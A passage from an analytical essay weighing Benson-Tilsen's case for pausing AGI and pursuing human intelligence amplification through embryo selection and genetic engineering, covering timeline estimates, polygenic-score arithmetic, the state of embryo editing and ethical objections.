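Delaying AGI also gives slow plans more time, and Benson-Tilsen regards work towards a ban or a pause as a top priority. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), he asked how governments could indefinitely stop research aimed at making things more generally capable than humanity. He distinguished this from slowing down AI as a whole, and said he knew roughly nothing about policy. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly backs building it and scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely.

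His own view of AGI makes such a ban hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but if AGI depends on a few missing ideas, someone could work them out on a whiteboard. He expects a ban to stop some kinds of AGI research but probably not all of them.

He asks, "We pause, and then what?" He says a pause on its own holds off the danger without fixing its cause. He argues that people should spend the pause working towards an "out", a card player's term for a card that would rescue a losing hand. He thinks human intelligence amplification (HIA) is an out because much more intelligent people might solve alignment, or find a way to keep a stronger ban in force.

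If there is only one way out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer, because the outcome depends only on whether it arrives before AGI, and either change moves its arrival a year earlier relative to AGI. In 2023 he had written only that enhancing humans a year sooner is "almost as valuable" as delaying AGI by a year. That claim is safer because a longer pause helps every possible way out, including ones nobody has thought of yet, while faster progress on HIA helps only one.

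A year's pause may also delay AGI by less than a year. Ord warns that computing power could pile up during the pause, leaving many developers just below the permitted limit and ready to race as soon as the limit is lifted. He prefers a moratorium, which stays in force until society decides to end it, to a pause, which suggests that work will resume automatically. If chips were piling up, governments could extend the restrictions to the few companies that make chipmaking equipment.

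Benson-Tilsen also hopes to slow AGI by persuading the people who build it. He calls the skill this requires "confrontation-worthy empathy". It means understanding someone deeply and precisely enough to tell them that everyone will die if their work succeeds, and have them take it in. The speaker would have to oppose the listener openly without disturbing the listener's own reflection, and make clear technical arguments while handling a painful conversation well. A clumsy attempt could harden the listener against later ones or ruin other people's chance to persuade them. He thinks therapists and people who practise "authentic relating" have some of the skill but don't set themselves hard enough problems, whereas mathematicians move on to harder questions once they can answer a given kind.

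He offers no example of this working on an AI developer. One commenter thought that telling people "everyone will die" was a failure of empathy, because researchers find it jarring to hear very confident claims about their own field that they strongly disagree with. Benson-Tilsen replied that he would first make clear that this was his own view and that he didn't expect the listener to share it. Another commenter agreed that the approach was possible, but said it was very hard even with one person and would have to work on nearly everyone, since a well-funded group of holdouts could carry on alone.

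Ord is more hopeful about changing minds on a large scale. He argues that laboratories refrain from cloning humans because most researchers don't want to do it, not because inspectors watch them all. He thinks researchers could come to see some kinds of AI work in the same way. Such a norm wouldn't require an extraordinary conversation with each developer, but developers would have to accept it while their companies were paying them to do the work it ruled out.

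### The case for working on the next few years

Many people in AI safety prefer strategies that could produce results before 2030. They want governments to adopt rules soon, and they want to use AI systems to speed up alignment research. Weaker, trusted models could monitor stronger ones, help train them, and do some of the research. Once a model can do a job, a funder can pay for as many copies as the budget allows, without finding and training more people.

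In a reply to Ord, Ryan Greenblatt argued for focusing on short timelines. He gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. He thought it easier to aim work at a near future that still resembles the present, and thought that early AGI would be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. He also expected work done for short timelines to remain useful if AGI came late, more than work done for long timelines would if AGI came early. Unlike work for early AGI, some work for late AGI can wait. One reader doubted that the focus was harmless, because AI companies justify pushing ahead by saying that AGI is coming soon anyway.

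Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early scenarios offer the most influence. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045, setting aside how likely each one is. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Two researchers separately estimated that this future would be 29% and 54% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, which they thought more likely to leave a handful of people in control of everything. By these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

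Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers can probably meet this condition and should focus on the early scenario. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so they should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. People working to improve what happens after a takeover is avoided should focus on 2045. Forethought warns that repeating the estimates on another day could have changed the order. The analysis gives funders good reason to look past 2027, but it supports Benson-Tilsen's 2022 plan less, because on average that plan would still be about 20 years from completion in 2045.

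Ord argues for a balanced portfolio because he is uncertain when AGI will arrive. His median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years away to a hundred. He gives it a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book or a new organisation that needs five years to have its effect keeps 80% of its expected value. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative is still far better after that discount. He wants the community as a whole to cover every plausible period while individuals specialise in what they are well placed to do, whether that is acting now or taking a rare chance to build a research field over a decade. He also thinks governments make the opposite mistake and pay far too little attention to early AGI.

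The discount is much larger for HIA. On Ord's forecast, a plan that matures in 2070 has a 10% to 50% chance of being in time, so it has to be two to ten times as valuable as a project with immediate results.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the fast projects are worth very little, because nobody can solve alignment in a few years. He compares the task to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon within 15 years. He doesn't expect AI assistants to help much, because he thinks alignment needs insight that current methods don't supply. In 2023 he wrote that if AGI comes in five years, everyone dies, and that people who can't help in that case should turn to slower projects.

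Benson-Tilsen's own model lets us calculate how pessimistic about fast alignment work someone must be to prefer the five-year head start. At a hazard rate of 5%, the chance of AGI within ten years is 40%. Fast work would match the head start's 2.4-point benefit if it lowered the chance of ruin in those early cases by 6 points. At a hazard rate of 10%, a reduction of only 0.7 points would be enough, even if the slow plan were certain to work in the end. So anyone with timelines that short who gives fast work at least a 1% chance of averting ruin should prefer it to the head start, if they cost the same. The Moon comparison conveys how hard Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is, but it can't justify ruling out a 1% chance.

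His objection also doesn't apply to near-term policy that delays AGI, since a delay doesn't require anyone to solve alignment quickly. People with short timelines have the most reason to combine such a delay with intelligence amplification. At a hazard rate of 10%, a 20-year pause starting now would raise the value of the same five-year head start from 0.4 points to about 3.6.

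## Could human intelligence amplification work, and would it lower the risk?

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen sets a target of creating many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the mean, and compares ways of reaching it. On a bell curve, about one person in 10^12 scores that high, so probably none of the eight billion people alive does. He thinks alignment depends on philosophical problems that the current population can't solve in the few decades available. He stops at seven because going further would add unnecessary risk.

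IQ scales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the target corresponds to an IQ of 205. No test can measure that, because an IQ score ranks someone against a reference group, and the group for 205 would need about a trillion people. The number can express how rare an ability is, or how far a genetic prediction has moved, but not what such a person could do. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect but sufficient proxy for problem-solving ability. By January 2026 he was describing strong amplification as a gain of 30 to 50 points, which would turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. This is easier to interpret, but it is less than half of the 105 points between an average person and his original target.

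### Why he chose reprogenetics

If a simple change to the brain would make people smarter without drawbacks, it should already have evolved. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and thinks there are several ways around it. A brain that burns more energy was once a serious burden, but it barely matters to people with plenty of food. Scientists can also select for a trait in the laboratory much more strongly than natural selection did, and people may accept trade-offs that would have left their ancestors with fewer descendants.

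Benson-Tilsen thinks most methods for adults are weak. Brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. The electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. Editing genes in an adult brain would miss many cells and come too late for the genes that act in childhood, so even optimistically he expects a gain of at most two or three standard deviations. Drugs might restore childhood learning abilities, but he says he hasn't studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. He thinks a software copy of a human brain could be made smarter, but that partial success might lead directly to dangerous AGI.

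He settled on reprogenetics, which uses genetics and reproductive technology to choose or change the genomes of future children. "This is the way that will work," he wrote. The simplest version is embryo selection, in which parents having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) test several embryos and implant the one with the best genetic prediction. Chromosome selection would go further by assembling a genome from the best individual chromosomes. In iterated selection, a laboratory would take cells through the kind of division that produces eggs and sperm, combine the best results, and repeat this for several generations without anyone being born. A laboratory could instead edit many genetic variants in a line of stem cells, a few at a time.

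The last three methods produce a cell with the desired DNA, but that cell still has to become a baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and an embryo with the wrong marks may not develop properly. Growing eggs or sperm from stem cells would be one way to get the marks right. Nobody fully understands how to do this for humans, and Benson-Tilsen considers it the main bottleneck.

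Many people would prefer adult methods because nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this is an advantage, and said in 2026 that he would probably join an adult programme if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without that much money, he expects the research to take decades. Geneticists can compare the DNA and test scores of large numbers of living people, so they have a good idea which variants to choose before anyone makes a child. Researchers have no such data on brain drugs or implants. Each experiment with these methods might take a year to produce one data point, and animals are poor substitutes because nobody can measure their intelligence in a way that carries over to people. Reprogenetics can also draw on a large existing demand from parents who want to prevent disease.

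Benson-Tilsen grants that he could easily be wrong. His point about data is good, but reprogenetics also needs slow experiments, because nobody will know how the first children turn out until they have grown up.

### How much genetic selection could add

Geneticists predict a trait such as IQ with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated how much parents gain on average by choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos instead of a random one:

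gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × r × √(ln n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait (15 for IQ) and r is the correlation between the score and the trait. The formula already accounts for siblings being more alike than strangers. With the scores available in 2019 and a typical five embryos, the gain was about 2.5 IQ points. The gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of n, so 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from 10.

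Parents selecting embryos choose among siblings, and polygenic scores for cognitive traits tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Among strangers, the scores also reflect differences in ancestry and family environment that correlate with genes. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* separates these influences from the effects of the genes themselves by comparing 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins, who share parents and age but inherit different mixes of their parents' DNA.

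Researchers at a genetics company recently tested a stronger score on siblings in Britain and the United States. A child whose score was one standard deviation higher than a sibling's had about 0.45 standard deviations more general ability, after a correction for the unreliability of the tests. The company keeps its algorithm secret, so outsiders can't verify the figure. With r = 0.45, the gain from ten embryos is 0.77 × 15 × 0.45 × √(ln 10), or 7.9 points. The formula slightly overestimates the gain for ten embryos, and an exact calculation gives 7.3.

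A sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the upper limit at about 6 points. The two estimates differ mainly because of the correction for unreliable tests. Without it, the company's score would give a gain of 5.8 points. Either gain is smaller than the 8-point change typically seen when one person retakes a test a month later.

The table shows how far each method would have to move the genetic score, assuming average parents, an r of 0.45, and effects that continue to add linearly.

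| Method | Increase in the genetic score (standard deviations) | Expected gain (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 embryos | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Best of 10 embryos | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Best of 10 versions of each of the 46 chromosomes | 7.4 | 50 |
| Iterated selection, using Benson-Tilsen's figure for its strength | 10 | 68 |
| His target | 15.6 | 105 |

The chromosome row assumes that all 46 contribute equally. Choosing chromosomes separately is much more powerful than choosing among embryos because even the best embryo carries many mediocre chromosomes. To reach the target by embryo selection alone, average parents would need more embryos than there are atoms in the observable universe. In his overview, Benson-Tilsen used a weaker score than the company's and estimated that iterated selection would add about 50 points.

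Some children would gain more than the average by chance. With an average gain of 68 points, roughly 1 child in 400 would reach seven standard deviations above the mean, so 100,000 such children would include about 250. That makes his target look less absurd, but only if outcomes keep rising in a straight line with polygenic score. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* finds that they do for people up to three standard deviations from the average score. Those at the top of that range did one to two standard deviations better than average on cognitive and educational outcomes. Nobody has tested scores seven standard deviations above average, let alone 15.

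### Where the technology stood in 2026

Benson-Tilsen has been trying to speed this work up through the Berkeley Genomics Project. He and his co-founder, Rachel Reid, organise events, publish technical plans and put scientists in touch with funders. In December 2025 the project had enough money to keep operating, but described itself as a largely unproven team of two without a trained biologist or geneticist. Rafe Kennedy, who donated $7,000, guessed in a comment on its fundraising page, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, that the plan would halve existential risk if it worked and AGI came late enough.

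About 100 people attended the project's first summit in June 2025, and the project scheduled another for June 2026. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), several start-ups were interested in editing human embryos. Preventive says it wants to correct devastating genetic diseases. Bootstrap Bio has made intelligence part of its pitch. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom then started Origin Genomics.

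Embryo editing still has serious technical problems. The usual tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair it, but sometimes it cuts elsewhere, and sometimes the repair goes wrong. In one 2020 study, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. A newer technique, prime editing, avoids cutting through both strands of DNA. Researchers using it in body cells reduced unintended insertions and deletions to fewer than 1 in 500 edits, but scientists have tested it much less in embryos.

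Another problem is mosaicism, in which different cells of one embryo have different edits. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't tell whether the rest are healthy. Benson-Tilsen's preferred methods might avoid this, because a laboratory could check the DNA of a cell line before making an embryo from it. Those methods would still require solving the problem of the chemical marks.

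For about a decade, the US Congress has attached a rider to federal spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos, which effectively makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Some companies have discussed working abroad. One biologist told the 2025 summit that a well-funded group could probably do it in 12 to 24 months, but three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that research into the risks would take "much more than a decade".

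Embryo selection faces fewer obstacles, and companies already sell it. But *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, reports that fertility clinics don't offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready.

### Would the children arrive in time?

Benson-Tilsen agrees that reprogenetics would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong reprogenetics technically possible in 5 to 10 years. The children would then need 15 to 20 years to grow up, so even if the money were available now, they would start contributing between about 2046 and 2056. If AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it hasn't arrived by then is between 21% and 36%.

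Another commenter expected amplification to take about 50 years, because he thought researchers would have to watch a lightly modified generation grow up without serious problems before making larger changes. This seems closer to how regulators would behave. Benson-Tilsen's estimate covers only the technology, and he accepts that regulation and slow uptake would add to it. He still thinks making such a distant way out arrive sooner is worth a good deal, for the reasons he gave in 2022.

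### Would smarter people make AGI safer?

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen gives his reasons for thinking that intelligence amplification would lower existential risk. He begins with a "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would lower the risk, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's level were the best one, so raising it probably helps. He also argues that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Someone can build a dangerous AI by trial and error, but a safe one may have to work the first time, which requires more thinking in advance. He also expects that much smarter AI researchers would see the danger and make it harder for less able colleagues to dismiss the warnings.

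He made the opposite case in part 2, though he doesn't believe every argument in it. He separates "Red" AGI research, which scales up proven ideas using huge data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Smarter people would directly speed up Blue research more than Red, because it depends more on difficult ideas. A ban would also struggle more to stop Blue research. Smarter people might speed up regulation very little, because persuading the public and negotiating laws depend more on time and legwork than on brilliance.

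Smarter people might also speed up alignment less than AGI research. An AGI researcher can try an idea and see whether it works, combine it with others, and share the work among many people. Alignment researchers often can't test their ideas before AGI exists, and they have to understand a long series of earlier failures before they can make progress. Even an equal speedup wouldn't be enough. If AGI needed another 50 years of work at today's pace and alignment needed 100, doubling the speed of both would still leave alignment 25 years behind. For alignment to be solved first, it would have to speed up more than twice as much as AGI research.

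Benson-Tilsen adds that alignment research benefits most from extremely smart people, whereas AGI research also benefits from somewhat smart ones. This is a problem for his argument because embryo selection, which is already on sale, offers a few IQ points, while the methods that might produce extraordinary people don't exist yet. The reversal test doesn't settle the matter either because, as he points out, society has adapted to today's level of intelligence, and a sudden change could weaken whatever ability it has to control dangerous technology.

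Several critics doubted that intelligence leads people to the right priorities. One commenter observed that millions of people are smarter than he is, yet almost none work on the risk from AI, and cited the mathematician Terence Tao as one who doesn't. Kennedy feared that John von Neumann, one of the twentieth century's most gifted mathematicians, might have chosen to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen himself offers the comparison of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. He told the first commenter that he was still thinking the question through but expected amplification to remain valuable, and that the upbringing of children with amplified intelligence and the ideas around them also mattered. In 2026 he added that if enough people become very intelligent, some should also happen to be wise.

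That reply is reasonable, but it means the benefit depends on how many amplified people there are and how they are raised, as well as on their ability. The evidence from people alive today favours the critics, although none of those people is as intelligent as the people Benson-Tilsen hopes to produce.

He also hopes amplification would weaken the motive to build AGI, since people could cure diseases without it. Commenters on *New cause area*, his March 2026 appeal to the effective altruism movement, found this implausible. One said that people are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to arrive sooner and cost less than brilliant humans. Benson-Tilsen answered that he was thinking more of the public argument over a global ban, in which people object that AI might cure cancer. Amplification would let supporters of a ban promise the same cures by another route.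 But AI companies say those cures will come soon, and the amplified children wouldn't start work until the middle of the century, so the argument is unlikely to persuade many people. Benson-Tilsen himself presumes the effect wouldn't be very large.

Another commenter pointed out that removing lead from the environment can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a fantastic intervention, but he wanted more people of very high intelligence, and he noted that lead can only be removed once.

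### Ethical objections

Mistakes in a child's DNA could harm that child and pass to later generations, and the child can't consent to the risk. Benson-Tilsen concedes that adult methods have the advantage here, but he argues that the same technology could make children exceptionally healthy and mentally stable. When a commenter worried that selecting for intelligence might also cause mental illness, he answered that higher IQ is mostly associated with less mental illness, apart from a slight link with autism.

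This doesn't fully answer the objection about consent. Almost any child would later want to have been spared a serious disease, but Benson-Tilsen's background reason for increasing intelligence is to protect humanity from AGI. He recognises the problem and wants a "motivational firewall" so that nobody can pressure parents by citing a benefit to humanity. He intends his public case for reprogenetics to hold even for people who don't worry about AGI.

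Ishii (2026) argues in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that the practice creates false expectations, encourages parents to treat children as objects, and stigmatizes some traits. He wants policymakers to consider banning it, with a possible later exception for serious diseases that appear in adulthood.

Rich parents would probably get the technology first, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. Most polygenic scores also come from the DNA of people with European ancestry, so the scores work less well for other people. A commenter feared that people who used the technology would come to see those who didn't as inferior and treat them that way, but Benson-Tilsen expects the children to vary too much to form a distinct group. He wants the technology to become cheap and widely available, and to develop first in a liberal and diverse democracy. Those are sensible aims, but neither he nor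 the start-ups can guarantee them.

Some effective altruists wanted no discussion of the subject. One argued that reopening any debate on eugenics (the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children) drives people away from the movement and damages its work in poorer countries. Several people told Undark that a blogger known for promoting race science had attended the 2025 summit, which Benson-Tilsen could neither confirm nor deny. He says he opposes racism and any policy that pays or forces people to have children or not to have them, and he believes the decision belongs to parents.

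Leaving the choice to parents doesn't remove the pressure on them. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, gave Undark the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin colour. Benson-Tilsen accepts that parents could face this pressure, but he would still begin with broad freedom and restrict particular uses if they went wrong. He reasons that a society can see the harm a permitted use is doing, but can't learn how a forbidden one would have turned out. However, it might take a generation to see how a permitted use affects children.
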